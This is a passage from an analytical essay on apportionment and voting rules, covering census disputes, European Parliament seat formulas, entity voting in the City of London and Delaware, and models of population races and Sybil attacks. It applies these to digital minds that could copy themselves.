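The argument about the weight of votes is the best of the three. It has an uncomfortable precedent in the three-fifths clause, which also gave some voters extra power because of neighbours who could not vote. But the comparison is limited, because noncitizens, unlike the enslaved people counted under that clause, are free, nobody brings them to a state to gain seats he will control, and many of them or their children will later vote there. Given the Constitution's current wording, the argument also supports an amendment more than it supports reinterpreting "persons" by regulation.

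### Where the census rule stands

The bureau took comments until 2 November 2026 and received nearly 150,000. Leaked drafts of the final text, described in Talking Points Memo's *The Census Bureau's Eyebrow-Raising Justification for Sweeping 2030 Changes*, show the bureau going ahead and splitting the proposal into two rules. One ends the census questions on race and ethnicity. The other changes who is counted, and now also includes US nationals who are not citizens, such as American Samoans. The news site reported that the bureau could publish both rules within days. A coalition that campaigns against the changes found that 88 per cent of the comments opposed them.

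The draft also affects citizens. In 2020 the bureau counted people where they lived and slept most of the time. It now wants that address to match their tax records. About 38 million people do not file tax returns, many because they earn too little, according to a Coalition on Human Needs report described in The New Republic's *Trump Census Rule Change Could Leave Millions of Americans Uncounted*. The report also found that up to 30 million more have a tax address that does not match their 2020 census address. The coalition is an advocacy group and treats all of these people as at risk of being missed, so its total of about 20 per cent of the population is best read as an upper limit. A far smaller error could move a seat, since New York would have kept one after the 2020 census if 89 more of its residents had been counted.

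Lawsuits are almost certain, and New York's attorney general said on the day of the announcement that she was exploring her options. Marcum (2026), in *The Census Residency Requirements Proposed Regulation is Likely to Be Finalized*, expects the administration to adopt the rule nearly unchanged. He thinks Congress is unlikely to override a veto to block it, though it could withhold funding. He thinks the most likely way for the rule to end is for the next administration to reverse it after taking office in January 2029, fifteen months before the count. Seats would still be reapportioned on the schedule Congress set in 1929, but their division would depend on which president's officials had last defined a resident.

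### Nigeria's censuses

Americans who argue about whom to count mostly accept that the people counted exist, but Nigerian politicians in the 1960s and 1970s accused each other of inventing people. Nigeria had three regions when it became independent in 1960. The 1952–53 census had put a little over half of its people in the Northern Region, which therefore had 174 of the 312 seats in the federal house, enough to govern alone if its members voted together. Southern politicians expected a new census to end that majority.

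Officials held the census in May 1962, and each region had a large say in its own count. The first returns gave the southern regions a slightly larger combined population than the North. Some districts in the Eastern Region reported that their population had more than doubled in nine years, and the census chief questioned their figures. Northern officials then rechecked their region and reported that the first count had missed about eight million people, which restored the northern majority. The prime minister, Abubakar Tafawa Balewa, a northerner, threw out the results and ordered a second census.

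Nigeria's census of November 1963 counted 55.7 million people, 29.8 million of them in the North. That total implied growth of nearly 6 per cent a year since the early 1950s, about twice the highest rate that births could plausibly have produced. The Eastern government rejected the figures and took the federal government to the Supreme Court, which dismissed the case. The North kept its majority in the seats allocated for the 1964 election, with 167 of 312. Every region had a motive to inflate its numbers, and once one region was suspected of doing so, any other region that counted honestly would only have lost seats. Officials who could copy digital minds could create extra members before a census instead of inventing them.

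The military government held the next census in 1973 and sent soldiers out with the enumerators. The provisional total was 79.8 million, with about 64 per cent in the northern states. The Western State appeared to have fewer people than ten years earlier, which its leaders refused to believe. A new military ruler, Murtala Mohammed, cancelled the results in 1975 and went back to the 1963 figures.

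Those figures remained the official base until 1991, although hardly anyone trusted them. Nigeria formally had an indexed system, but its politicians could not agree on a new count, so the country kept dividing power by the old one for 28 years, much as Lebanon did with its 1932 census. The 1991 census left out questions about religion and ethnic group to give people fewer reasons to cheat. It counted about 89 million Nigerians, tens of millions fewer than demographers had projected from the earlier counts.

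## Sliding scales of seats, and votes for companies

A rule can also give larger populations more seats, but less than proportionally, as the European Parliament's degressive proportionality does. *Degressive Representation of Member States in the European Parliament 2019–2024* (Pukelsheim and Grimmett, 2018) describes a political bargain in which populous countries accept fewer seats than their share of the population would give them so that small countries can have more.

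### The European Parliament

The EU treaty gives every member state at least 6 and at most 96 seats in the European Parliament, and limits the Parliament to 750 members plus its president. Between those limits, the number of people per seat must rise with a country's population. The European Council, where the national leaders meet, applies this test before rounding, because rounding to whole seats can leave a larger country with fewer people per seat than a smaller one.

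The EU treaty contains no formula for dividing the European Parliament's seats among countries. National leaders must agree unanimously on the division before each election, with the Parliament's consent. For 2024 to 2029 they settled on 720 seats, which Agence Europe's *Composition of European Parliament for 2024-2029 term ratified* lists by country.

In 2011 Andrew Duff, the member of the Parliament in charge of the question, wanted a formula that was "impartial to politics", according to Pukelsheim (2024), in *Composition of the European Parliament*. A group of mathematicians met in Cambridge to find one, and their proposal appears in the European Parliament's *The allocation between the EU Member States of the seats*. The Cambridge Compromise works as follows:

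1. Give every state five seats.
2. Divide each state's population by a common number, round the result up, and add that many seats.
3. Cut any total above 96 back to 96.
4. Adjust the common number until the seats add up to the size of the house.

Rounding up gives even the smallest state a sixth seat. Pukelsheim therefore presents the formula in two parts. Each of the 27 states gets six seats, 162 in all, which treats states equally. The other 558 seats are allocated by population up to the cap, which treats people equally.

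With 720 seats and the populations of 2022, the common number is about 754,000. Sweden had 10.45 million people, and 10,450,000 / 754,000 is 13.9, which rounds up to 14. Adding five gives 19 seats. Germany's 83.2 million people would give it 111 seats plus five, or 116, so the cap removes 20.

| State | Population, 2022 | Cambridge Compromise | Seats now | Representation ratio now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
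| Malta | 0.52 million | 6 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Sweden | 10.45 million | 19 | 21 | 1.25 |
| France | 67.8 million | 95 | 81 | 0.74 |
| Germany | 83.2 million | 96 | 96 | 0.72 |

France's last seat depends on which population estimate officials use, but on any recent estimate the formula would move many seats to France, Italy and Spain. By this calculation, 18 of the 27 states would lose one to three seats. Plus' *Democratic dilemmas* explains that an earlier version of this problem made governments resist the formula. Three mathematicians, including Pukelsheim and Grimmett, then devised the Power Compromise, which raises each population to a power below 1 before dividing, so that large countries' numbers shrink the most. One version for the present Parliament uses a power of about 0.81 and a base of four seats. It gives Malta 6 seats, Sweden 21, France 82 and Germany 96, almost exactly what the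 governments had already negotiated. That made it easier to accept, but a formula chosen because it reproduces the current bargain is less impartial than Duff had hoped. In their 2023 decision, the leaders asked the Parliament to propose a permanent method by the end of 2026.

All of these rules reward growth less than strict proportion does. If Sweden's population doubled and no other country's changed, the Cambridge Compromise would take it from 19 seats to about 32 instead of 38. Germany would gain nothing by growing, because it is already at the ceiling of 96 seats. A population that doubled ten times by copying would hit the same ceiling, which is 13 per cent of the 720-seat house.

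Each state, however, has its own ceiling and its own five base seats. If Germany split into two equal countries and both joined, they would together have about 115 seats under the same formula. In practice nobody divides a country to gain 20 seats, and all existing members must consent to a new one. But such a cap is only as strong as the rule about what counts as a separate group, and for companies that rule can be weak.

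### Business voters in the City of London

The City of London, the capital's financial district, has its own local council, and businesses there can appoint voters. About 8,600 people live in the City and about 600,000 work there, which Democracy Club (2024) reports is the usual justification for the business vote. Parliament abolished the business vote in the rest of Britain in 1969.

Under the *City of London (Ward Elections) Act 2002*, a body with up to five workers appoints one voter. It appoints another for each further five workers, up to 50 workers, and then one more for each further 50.

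| Workforce | Calculation | Voters | Workers per voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 + 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 + 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 10 + 19 | 29 | 34 |

According to Wright's *Limited competition in City of London elections this year*, the voters whom firms appoint cast their ballots as individuals and make up about two-thirds of the electorate. If every worker had a vote, residents would make up little more than 1 per cent. The sliding scale accounts for part of the difference between that figure and residents' actual share, and firms that never register probably account for some of the rest.

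As with the European seats, a scale that gives large bodies less per head rewards splitting. A firm of 1,000 people would appoint 200 voters if it were 20 firms of 50. But the law makes splitting expensive, because only a body that occupies premises in the City can appoint voters, and each of the 20 firms would need its own. A firm with several offices can appoint voters for each, but BBC's *The City* notes that the offices must not be physically linked. Under the main test in the 2002 Act, an appointed voter must also have worked for the same body for the previous twelve months, with a principal place of work in the City throughout. Without splitting, a large firm has to employ 500 more people in the City to appoint ten more voters.

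### One vote for each company in Delaware

*In Delaware, corporations can vote in local elections* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that Delaware has for decades given businesses more voting rights than any other US state. Its towns mostly allot these votes by entity rather than by number of workers.

Newark, a university city, held a referendum in June 2018 on borrowing $27.6 million for a stormwater pond, a park and other works. Its charter gave one vote to each corporation or limited liability company (LLC) that owned property in the city, however much it owned. Developers often set up a separate LLC for each project so that a lawsuit over one building does not put the others at risk. A person who represented several companies could vote once for each (Shannon, 2019, *Newark asks state to eliminate LLC voting rights from city charter*). The general counsel of one development group cast 31 votes.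 Other developers cast ten, nine, eight, eight and five votes, and representatives of one of them cast three more.

These 74 votes did not affect the outcome, because all four questions passed by at least 769 votes, according to the results certified by the City of Newark (2018). But the polling place for non-resident owners received only about 118 ballots, so if the developers voted there, a few people cast well over half of them. On the fourth question, the non-resident owners voted no by 67 to 50, while the city's six districts voted yes by 1,518 to 523. In a close referendum, the same companies could have decided the outcome.

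Some later accounts date the 31 votes to 2019, the year the city acted on them. In March 2019 the council voted unanimously to ask the state legislature for a charter change, and the resulting law, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend the Charter of the City of Newark*, took the vote away from corporations. Non-resident owners who were human beings and US citizens kept one vote each, however many parcels they owned.

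Seaford, a city in southern Delaware, later asked for a charter that would let businesses vote in its elections. To avoid Newark's problem, the bill would have limited each person to one ballot, according to *Will Businesses Get the Right to Vote in Seaford, Delaware?* in The Well News. Critics still objected that it would give corporations a voice at the residents' expense. The legislature ended its session without taking up the bill, according to The New American, a right-wing magazine.

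Fenwick Island, a beach town with about 400 full-time residents, has had such a rule since 2008. Any Delaware company, partnership or trust that owns property there may register to vote, under a principle the charter calls "one person/entity, one vote". According to WHYY's *‘The stuff of science fiction’*, 214 entities were registered, making up 12 per cent of the town's voters. They cast 109 votes in the 2024 election, nearly a quarter of the total. In that election, the last winning candidate finished 55 votes ahead of the only losing one.

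Spotlight Delaware reports that no person there may vote more than once, whether as a resident or for a company. But the charter does not limit how many entities can register for one property or set a minimum share that each must own. Each entity votes through an adult citizen who holds its power of attorney, so an owner with five companies could apparently name five different people to vote for them.

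The town has a reasonable defence. Its mayor told WHYY that the vast majority of these entities are family or marital trusts set up to pass on a home. Fenwick Island has let non-resident owners vote since 1953, and if trusts couldn't vote, a couple who put their beach house in one would lose a vote that their neighbours keep. Delaware House Republicans (2026) also report the town's argument that the owners pay its taxes and must obey its ordinances. But a town can protect these couples without letting companies vote. Rehoboth Beach, farther up the coast, treats a person who both created and manages a revocable trust as the owner of its property, so the vote belongs to that person.

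The American Civil Liberties Union of Delaware sued, arguing that votes by entities dilute human votes and violate the state constitution's requirement that elections be "free and equal". Judge Karsnitz dismissed the case in May 2026, reasoning that the elections are equal because every human and every entity has one vote of the same weight (Karsnitz, 2026, *American Civil Liberties Union of Delaware v. The Town of Fenwick Island*). He conceded that it was frightening to imagine faceless corporations, or the computer HAL from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, controlling a small town, but called this "the stuff of science fiction" and left the policy to legislators.

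His test does not detect the problem in Newark, where each of the lawyer's 31 ballots had the same weight as anyone else's and each company had only one. Giving every entity an equal vote protects human voters only if no one can create more entities at will.

On 30 June the Delaware General Assembly passed *House Bill 430* (2026), a constitutional amendment that would allow only natural persons to vote in any election in the state, but the next General Assembly must pass it again. Bouthier (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court pauses appeal on corporations voting*, reported that the state's Supreme Court paused the appeal in the Fenwick Island case in November. The pause gives legislators time to consider the amendment, according to CoastTV's *Delaware Supreme Court pauses Fenwick Island corporate voting lawsuit*. No election currently depends on the result, because the town cancelled its August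 2026 vote for lack of candidates, according to Delaware Public Media's *ACLU of Delaware's opening brief in case against Fenwick filed* (2026).

### What it costs to add a voter

Forming a company in Delaware takes some paperwork and a few hundred dollars in fees. The state has 2.1 million registered corporations, more than twice its number of human residents. Where each entity gets a vote, the only other expense is meeting the voting rule's requirements. Newark required each entity to hold a parcel of land, so the lawyer's companies needed 31 parcels between them, though a single company holding all 31 would have had one vote. Fenwick Island requires only a share of a parcel, and its charter sets no minimum share. Limiting each human to one ballot helps, because an owner must then find another person to cast each extra vote. Friends and relatives are harder to find than LLCs, but recruiting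 them costs much less than the salaries a City firm would have to pay to gain votes.

The City's scale therefore looks sturdier than a vote for each entity, because it counts something that is hard to fake. This is one comparison between different places and kinds of election, so it supports the point but doesn't prove it. Economists have studied more formally what happens when voters can create extra identities. A measure that is hard to fake can still be unfair. Dover, Delaware, once weighted votes on annexing land by the assessed value of each voter's property. Valuable land is hard to fake, but in 1974 the state's Supreme Court held that the weighting burdened the right to vote.

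Allocating voters by number of workers works only because a firm cannot manufacture workers. If the City counted digital minds as staff, a firm with 1,000 workers could start 99,000 instances and go from 29 voters to 2,009, and the twelve-month condition would only delay this by a year. The sliding scale would give the firm fewer voters per instance but would not cap the total. A reliable measure for digital minds would have to be one that copying does not increase.

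The comparison with companies also fails because a vote is meant to represent interests, and a company has none apart from those of its owners, workers, customers and other people it affects. When Newark took votes away from companies, human owners kept their own, so no citizen lost their only vote. The lawyer's 31 ballots represented the people behind one development group, so counting them as one would have left nobody out. A digital mind, by definition, has interests that matter for their own sake. Thirty-one copies of one might all vote the same way, but each could be harmed, so counting them as one because they share an original might leave out 30 of them.

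Kerri Evelyn Harris, a sponsor of the Delaware amendment, argued that governments derive their legitimacy "from the consent of human beings" (Delaware House Democrats, *House Passes Legislation to Strengthen the Democratic Process in the First State*, 2026). This is a convincing argument against votes for hotels and holding companies, because the human beings behind them can consent for themselves. Applied to digital minds, it would assume that only human consent counts, which is the point in dispute. The amendment also bars "corporations and other artificial entities" from being deemed natural persons for voting (LegiScan, *House Bill No. 430*, 2026). A court might well read those words to cover a digital mind, even if a future law recognised it as a natural person for other purposes.

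## Statistical studies of unequal and corrected representation

The case histories show that politicians fought over seats, but not how much an extra seat benefited the people it represented. Political scientists have measured this by comparing places that have many seats per person with places that have few. The best studies follow the same places before and after a court or a new law changed their number of seats.

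### Measuring malapportionment across countries

In *The Value of a Vote*, Samuels and Snyder (2001) calculated malapportionment for 78 countries with the index now named after them. Malapportionment was higher in lower houses with single-member districts. In upper houses, federalism and country size explained much of the variation. African and especially Latin American countries scored high. A country that elects its whole legislature in one nationwide vote scores zero because it has no districts to compare. Pew Research Center (2025) counts 13 such countries.

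In a more recent set of 65 democracies, Beramendi, Boix and colleagues (*Distorted Democracies*, 2022) found average malapportionment of 0.06 for lower houses, or about six misplaced seats in every hundred, and 0.26 for upper houses in the 13 countries with data. They also tested the common belief that malapportionment helps the right, and found that over-represented districts leaned left in almost half of the legislatures. For example, thinly populated parts of Mexico and Peru vote for the left, while under-represented Madrid votes for the right. In more than half of the lower-house elections, malapportionment accounted for only about a tenth of the gap between voters' economic views and those of their legislators. The estimates assume that everyone who votes for a party shares its position.

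*Malapportionment in Space and Time* (Kamahara, Wada and Kasuya, 2021) illustrates a flaw in the index with four imaginary states sharing six seats.

| State | Population | Seats, first division | Seats, second division | Seats, third division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4,000 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 15,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 80,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Samuels-Snyder index** | | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.633 |
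| **Alternative measure** | | 1.110 | 1.022 | 0.989 |

In the first division, a member from B represents 1,333 people and a member from C represents 15,000. In the third, the figures are 4,000 and 5,000, which is much fairer. The index does not change because B and C both have more than their share of seats throughout, and moving a seat from one over-represented state to another leaves the total surplus the same. The alternative measure, which comes from statistics, is

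$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{s_i}$$

where *p* is a state's share of the population and *s* its share of seats. Exact proportion gives zero. It has a flaw of its own, since a place with people and no seats, like Manchester before 1832, makes *D* infinite.

This measure has the advantage of separating inequality between states from inequality between districts within a state. Kamahara and colleagues calculated it for 440 elections in 112 countries between 1925 and 2017. Inequality rose in India while district boundaries were frozen, and it rose and fell in Canada, which redraws its districts regularly. In the United States it dropped sharply in the 1960s, almost entirely because districts within states became more equal. The automatic rule of 1929 was already dividing House seats among the states fairly evenly by population, but state legislatures drew the districts.

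### Baker v. Carr, Reynolds v. Sims and state money

State legislatures also drew their own districts. Tennessee's legislature had not reapportioned its seats since 1901, although the state constitution required it to do so every ten years. City voters sued, and in *Baker v. Carr* (1962) the Supreme Court held that federal courts could hear their complaint. Two years later, in *Reynolds v. Sims*, a case from Alabama, the Court required both chambers of every state legislature to have districts of roughly equal population. On the same day it ruled against New York, where the largest assembly district had nearly twelve times as many citizens as the smallest, according to the opinion on FindLaw.

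Some of the inequality was deliberate. In *Why Did a Majority of Californians Vote to Limit Their Own Power?*, Ansolabehere, Snyder and Woon (1999) count 28 states that apportioned their lower houses by population and their upper houses by geography just before *Baker*. Half had done so since their first constitutions, and the rest had adopted the system by amendment. The court ended these arrangements as well as Tennessee's failure to redraw its districts, and by 1972 districts were nearly equal in population everywhere.

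For researchers this was a rare chance, because the change in seats came from judges, not from the legislators who divided up the money. Ansolabehere, Gerber and Snyder (2002), in *Equal Votes, Equal Money*, traced what happened to state payments to local governments. Their working paper of 2000 sets out the design in detail:

1. They used counties as the unit, 3,022 of them in 48 states, because county boundaries stay put when legislative districts move.
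2. For each county they calculated a representation ratio for 1960, averaged over the two chambers.
3. They recorded how much state money per person went to the county's local governments, relative to the state average, in 1957 and 1962 and again in 1977 and 1982.
4. They compared the change in money with the change in representation, allowing for changes in poverty, income and turnout.

Before the rulings, counties with more seats per person received more money per person. Afterwards, counties that lost seats also lost money, and the expected pattern appeared in 47 of the 48 states. By 1980, a county's seats per person before the rulings hardly predicted the money it received. This helps rule out a lasting cause unrelated to seats, since rural counties should then have kept getting more money.

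The main estimate is an elasticity of 0.17, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in representation increased money per person by about 0.17 per cent. Ansolabehere and colleagues describe this loosely as almost 20 per cent more for a county whose representation doubled. An elasticity of 0.17 implies an increase of about 12.5 per cent for a doubling (2^0.17 ≈ 1.125).

They then estimated what each county would have received in 1980 if the old districts had survived. The table groups counties by how well represented they had been.

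| Counties, from least to best represented in 1960 | Average representation ratio | People, 1980 | Yearly effect of equal districts, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 5% | 0.49 | 61.7 million | +$87 |
| 5–10% | 0.72 | 25.0 million | +$42 |
| 10–25% | 0.94 | 82.4 million | +$8 |
| 25–50% | 1.22 | 32.1 million | −$27 |
| 50–75% | 1.58 | 20.4 million | −$63 |
| 75–90% | 2.09 | 10.2 million | −$105 |
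| 90–95% | 2.85 | 2.7 million | −$154 |
| Top 5% | 5.50 | 2.7 million | −$268 |

The published article estimates that about $7 billion a year was diverted to formerly under-represented counties. In the working paper, the gains add up to $7.1 billion but the losses to only $4.4 billion. The two would match in a pure transfer, so $7 billion probably overstates the amount transferred. The direction of the effect does not depend on the exact amount.

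Earlier researchers had mostly found no effect because they looked at how much states spent in total. Democratic cities and Republican suburbs had both been short of seats, and their new legislators pulled total spending in opposite directions. One pair of researchers ran nearly 1,000 regressions and reported only the tenth or so that were statistically significant, which is not far above what chance could produce. Ansolabehere and colleagues also found no clear effect on total transfers, but equal districts did change which places got the money. Their data cover only payments to local governments, about a fifth of state revenue, and it is hard to reconstruct where the rest went.

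Knight's *Legislative Representation, Bargaining Power, and the Distribution of Federal Funds* compares projects that the two chambers of the US Congress wrote into spending bills between 1995 and 2003. Small states did better in the Senate, where every state has two members, than in the House. Since the same states appear in both chambers, their poverty or geography cannot easily explain the difference. *The Last Shall Be Last* examines spending by legislative district in six American states. It confirms the effect of malapportionment, and also finds that districts with more immigrants received significantly less money with many other factors held constant, so a group can have its share of seats and still do badly in the budget.

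### Japan after 1994

Japan's lower house had been badly malapportioned for decades when a 1994 electoral reform equalised representation to an unprecedented degree. Horiuchi and Saito (2003), in *Reapportionment and Redistribution*, studied how this affected subsidies to municipalities. Municipalities in over-represented districts received significantly more per person than those in under-represented ones, both before and after the reform. Like the American researchers, Horiuchi and Saito also compared changes in seats per person with changes in subsidies. The Japanese case is a less clean experiment because the reform also replaced the whole electoral system, which may have given legislators new reasons to spend money differently. But it suggests that the American result was not peculiar to state legislatures in the 1960s.

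Equal representation has not lasted without correction. Japanese courts treat a ratio of more than two to one between the largest and smallest districts as a warning sign. A 2022 law moved ten seats between prefectures, but Jiji Press' *Vote-Value Gap Tops 2 Times in 16 Japan Lower House Districts* reports that the number of districts over the benchmark rose from 8 in 2024 to 12 in 2025 and 16 in 2026, when the largest gap was 2.139. Adnkronos' *Max Vote-Value Gap Estimated at 2.274 Times for Japan Lower House* gives a higher figure, 2.274, based on census data. The smallest district, in Ishikawa, had lost residents after the January 2024 earthquake.

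The ratio is also a poor target, because a government can lower it by fixing a few extreme districts. After the Supreme Court objected to the map used in 1983, the government cut the ratio from 4.4 to 2.92, but the Samuels-Snyder index rose slightly, from 0.158 to 0.164.

### Ministers and street lights in India

India's freeze on each state's share of seats originally also froze the constituency boundaries within states. State legislatures kept their 1970s districts until 2008, while cities grew and villages shrank or grew more slowly. By 2007, a vote in Gujarat's smallest constituency was worth 25 times a vote in its largest.

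Bhavnani (2015), in *The Effects of Malapportionment on Cabinet Inclusion*, studied elections and state cabinets in the 17 largest states from 1977 to 2007. A representative whose constituency was one standard deviation larger was 22 per cent less likely to become a minister. Voters in large constituencies were therefore under-represented in the cabinet as well as in the legislature.

Bhavnani considered two explanations. Legislators from small constituencies might need less in return for joining a government, because they have fewer people to satisfy. Alternatively, parties might concentrate on small constituencies because there are more of them. When people move into a few places, the result is a few very large districts and many small ones, so a party that wants a majority of seats should court the small ones. His evidence favours the second explanation. The largest parties won a disproportionate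 number of small constituencies and then drew ministers from their own ranks. This implies that, in India and elsewhere, frozen constituency boundaries change what parties promise as well as how votes translate into seats.

The design is fairly strong, because national law froze the boundaries and the constituencies' populations became unequal for reasons state politicians did not control. But the study concerns state cabinets, so it does not establish that Bihar, which has too few seats in the national parliament, gets too few national ministers.

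Some places gained representation when new boundaries finally took effect in 2008. *The effects of malapportionment on economic development* (Bhavnani 2021) found that a 10 per cent increase in representation raised the brightness of night lights by 0.6 per cent. Researchers use satellite images of these lights to estimate economic activity where local income figures are poor. A 2020 draft of the study treats the redrawing as a natural experiment. The effect is small, but it is for a 10 per cent increase, and a gap of 25 to one is far larger.

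The evidence about India's states is weaker. *Delimitation, Malapportionment, and Federal Equity* (2025) reports that states with more than their proportional share of Lok Sabha seats receive much more money per person from the central government. The effect shrinks and loses statistical significance after controlling for permanent differences between states and for shocks common to all states in a given year. Seats may have no effect, and over-represented states may get more money for other reasons, such as being small or mountainous. Alternatively, the test may have had too little variation to detect an effect, because it relied on changes within each state over time, and under the freeze a state's ratio of seats to population changed only as fast as its population drifted.

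### Why members gave way in 1831

Judges forced American legislators to equalise their districts. Britain had no court with that power, and the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck have studied what led Parliament to act instead. Their paper *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015) examines the Swing riots, in which English farm labourers broke threshing machines and burned hayricks, mostly in the autumn and winter of 1830. They counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and compared the counts with the share of seats that reformers won there in the 1831 election. Reformers won a larger share of seats where there had been more riots nearby.

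This study measures the behaviour of the voters of 1831, a small and mostly propertied group, so it links unrest to MPs' support for reform through the choice of MPs. In a later article, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), Aidt and Franck studied how MPs themselves voted on the reform bill in March 1831. MPs from counties that stood to gain seats were more likely to support it, much as in the US House in the 1920s. Peaceful agitation also influenced the vote, and violence in towns had some influence, but rural violence did not.

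These findings fit together if the rural riots frightened voters into choosing different members but did not sway the sitting members. However, a farmer who saw ricks burning might have feared revolution or might have concluded that the labourers had a case, and we cannot tell which from a count of riots. Either way, the pressure came from people outside the legislature. That is a poor model for a society with digital minds, because a group without seats would have to make trouble to win them.

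### Seats and birth rates

India's freeze was based on the assumption that the prospect of seats might affect how many children people have, or at least how hard state governments worked to reduce births. No well-known study, including those described above, has tested this. Kamahara and colleagues, like the other researchers, take population change as given rather than as a possible effect of seat allocation.

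The nearest evidence concerns ethnic competition in general. In *The Political Economy of Fertility* (2013), Thorsten Janus modelled ethnic groups that compete over public money, and argued that large families benefit a group where diversity is high and institutions are weak. Across countries, fertility was higher where both conditions held. But countries with weak institutions also tend to be poor, with fewer girls in school and more infant deaths, all well-established reasons for large families. The study does not specifically examine seats.

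A convincing test would be hard to design because India imposed its freeze on every state at once, leaving no unfrozen states for comparison, and birth rates in the south were already falling. The reward per family was also tiny. On the 2011 census, India had about 2.2 million people per seat, so another child added less than a two-millionth of a seat to a state's claim. Any effect would have to run through governments, churches or parties that could influence many families together.

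### Extrapolating to a population that copies itself

The American estimates imply that a freeze on seats would leave most of the financial reward for growth in place, unless the budget also stopped allocating money by population, because money followed population much more closely than it followed seats. If a county doubled its population while its seats and the rest of a large state stayed the same, its representation ratio would halve. At an elasticity of 0.17, its money per person would fall by about 11 per cent, but its total money would rise by about 78 per cent because it would have twice as many people.

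This calculation is valid only if neither the money nor the seats caused the county's growth. The researchers could assume this because Americans do not move to a county or have children there to enlarge its delegation. Digital minds or their owners might well make copies for that purpose, and then population, seats and budget would all affect one another.

The range of the data is another limit. The groups of counties in the American table had average ratios between 0.49 and 5.5, whereas in the society of 90 human beings and 10 digital minds imagined earlier, a freeze pushed the ratios to about 0.1 and over 100. The researchers also averaged over years in which populations changed slowly. A population that doubled every month would grow 4,096-fold within one annual budget, far faster than any county, prefecture or Indian constituency in these studies.

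## Formal models of voting when numbers can be increased at will

The people in those studies did not raise children or move in order to win seats, but economists, computer scientists and political scientists have modeled what self-interested groups would do if they could add members for that purpose. Much of their reasoning also applies to digital minds, although none of them was writing about that subject.

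### The population race

Suppose two groups divide something valuable according to their numbers. Each can gain by growing while the other stays the same size. If both grow, their shares end up about the same, but both have used resources to add members.

Two economists, de la Croix and Dottori (2008), in *Easter Island's collapse*, modelled this with two clans that share an island's harvest. The clans have no property rights, so they bargain over the harvest, and both know that war will follow if the bargaining fails. The larger clan would probably win a war, so it gets more food without having to fight one. Clan 1's share is

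$$\theta = \gamma\omega + (1-\omega)\,\frac{N_1^{\mu}}{N_1^{\mu}+N_2^{\mu}}$$

where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of adults. The exponent μ measures how strongly numbers decide a war, and ω is the fraction of the harvest that a war would destroy. The term γ stands for clan 1's other advantages, such as better land or a chief with religious authority. If μ is 1 and ω is 0, each clan's share of the harvest equals its share of the population, as under an indexed rule.

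Adults in the model want children because children support them in old age. In the simplest case, the harvest is the same however many people work, and parents pay no direct cost for raising children. If each adult in clan 2 has *n*₂ children, the best number for clan 1 is

$$n_1 = \sqrt{\frac{N_2\,n_2}{N_1}}$$

Each clan therefore responds to the other's growth by growing more. Two clans of equal size settle on one child per adult, which keeps the population steady because a child has only one parent in the model. Both would do better with half a child per adult. Half as many workers would then share the same harvest, and each parent would receive a third more in old age. But each clan would gain by breaking an agreement to keep to that rate. If clan 2 kept to it, clan 1 would do best with 0.71 children per adult.

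The race is easier to see in a simulation that starts with clans of 90 and 100 adults. When each clan's share of the harvest is proportional to its size, the clans have 1.04 and 0.97 children per adult, and the smaller clan gets 49.1 per cent of the next generation's harvest. De la Croix and Dottori then made numbers count for more, with μ at 1.3, and assumed that a war destroys a tenth of the harvest. The clans then have 1.47 and 1.36 children per adult, which makes the next generation about 40 per cent larger than in the first case, but the smaller clan's share rises only to 49.2 per cent.

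In longer simulations, some pairs of clans exhaust the island's resources and die out. Researchers have since disputed whether Easter Island's population collapsed before Europeans arrived, so the model's logic is more convincing than its account of the island's history. De la Croix and Dottori suggest that the same motive could operate wherever a group benefits from its relative size. They mention the "revenge of the cradles" in nineteenth-century Quebec, where the population more than doubled in 40 years and many people saw a political purpose in the large families.

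They did not model a freeze, but one term in their equation, γω, is already frozen because it does not depend on numbers. If the clans' shares were fixed at half each, another child in clan 1 would add nothing to the clan's harvest and leave less for each of its workers, so the strategic motive to grow would disappear. In the simplest case, parents would do best with almost no children, which reflects how much the model leaves out about why people have families.

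The two clans also face the same costs, whereas a digital mind might add a member far more cheaply than a human family could. A standard contest model from economics can handle this difference. Let two groups compete for a prize worth *V* that they divide by population. Each new member costs the first group *a* and the second group *b*. If the first group adds *x* members and the second adds *y*, the first group's payoff is

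$$V\,\frac{x}{x+y} - ax$$

When each group makes its best reply to the other, the first group gets the share *b*/(*a* + *b*), and each group spends *V·ab*/(*a* + *b*)². With equal costs, each group gets half the prize and spends a quarter of the prize's value, so growth uses up half the prize without changing the division. If making a copy costs a thousandth as much as raising a child, the digital minds get 99.9 per cent of the prize and each group spends only about a tenth of 1 per cent of it, so less is wasted but the division is much more unequal. Under a freeze, the first group's payoff would be a fixed amount minus *ax*, so it would add nobody.

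### Voters with false identities

Someone who opens ten accounts on a website can vote ten times in its polls. *The Sybil Attack* (2002), by the computer scientist John Douceur, gave this kind of trick its name. The paper is about networks that protect data by storing it on several independent machines, which fails if one machine is posing as all of them.

Douceur proved that members of such a network cannot reliably stop one attacker from posing as many members unless a trusted authority certifies identities. They can require each identity to solve a puzzle that takes a computer some work, but an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as at least ten members. If the members do not run their tests simultaneously, the attacker can reuse the same machine and pass as any number. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers does not help, since enough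 false members can vouch for an unlimited number of others. In an election, a puzzle test would in effect give the most votes to whoever owned the most computing power.

If a society cannot check identities, it could still look for a voting rule that gives nobody a reason to fake them. Conitzer (2008), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified all the rules that meet these conditions:

- The rule uses only the votes and ignores who cast them.
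- It treats the options alike, which theorists call neutrality.
- No voter ever does better by abstaining.
- No voter ever does better by casting extra votes, whatever the other voters do.

He also assumed that extra votes are free. With two options, the most responsive rule that remains chooses an option if every vote is for it and otherwise tosses a coin. Wagman and Conitzer (2008) point out in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that this rule would toss a coin even if the vote were 100 to 1. With three or more options, the rule first draws two at random and then applies the two-option rule to them. It may also ignore the votes with some fixed probability, which makes it even less responsive.

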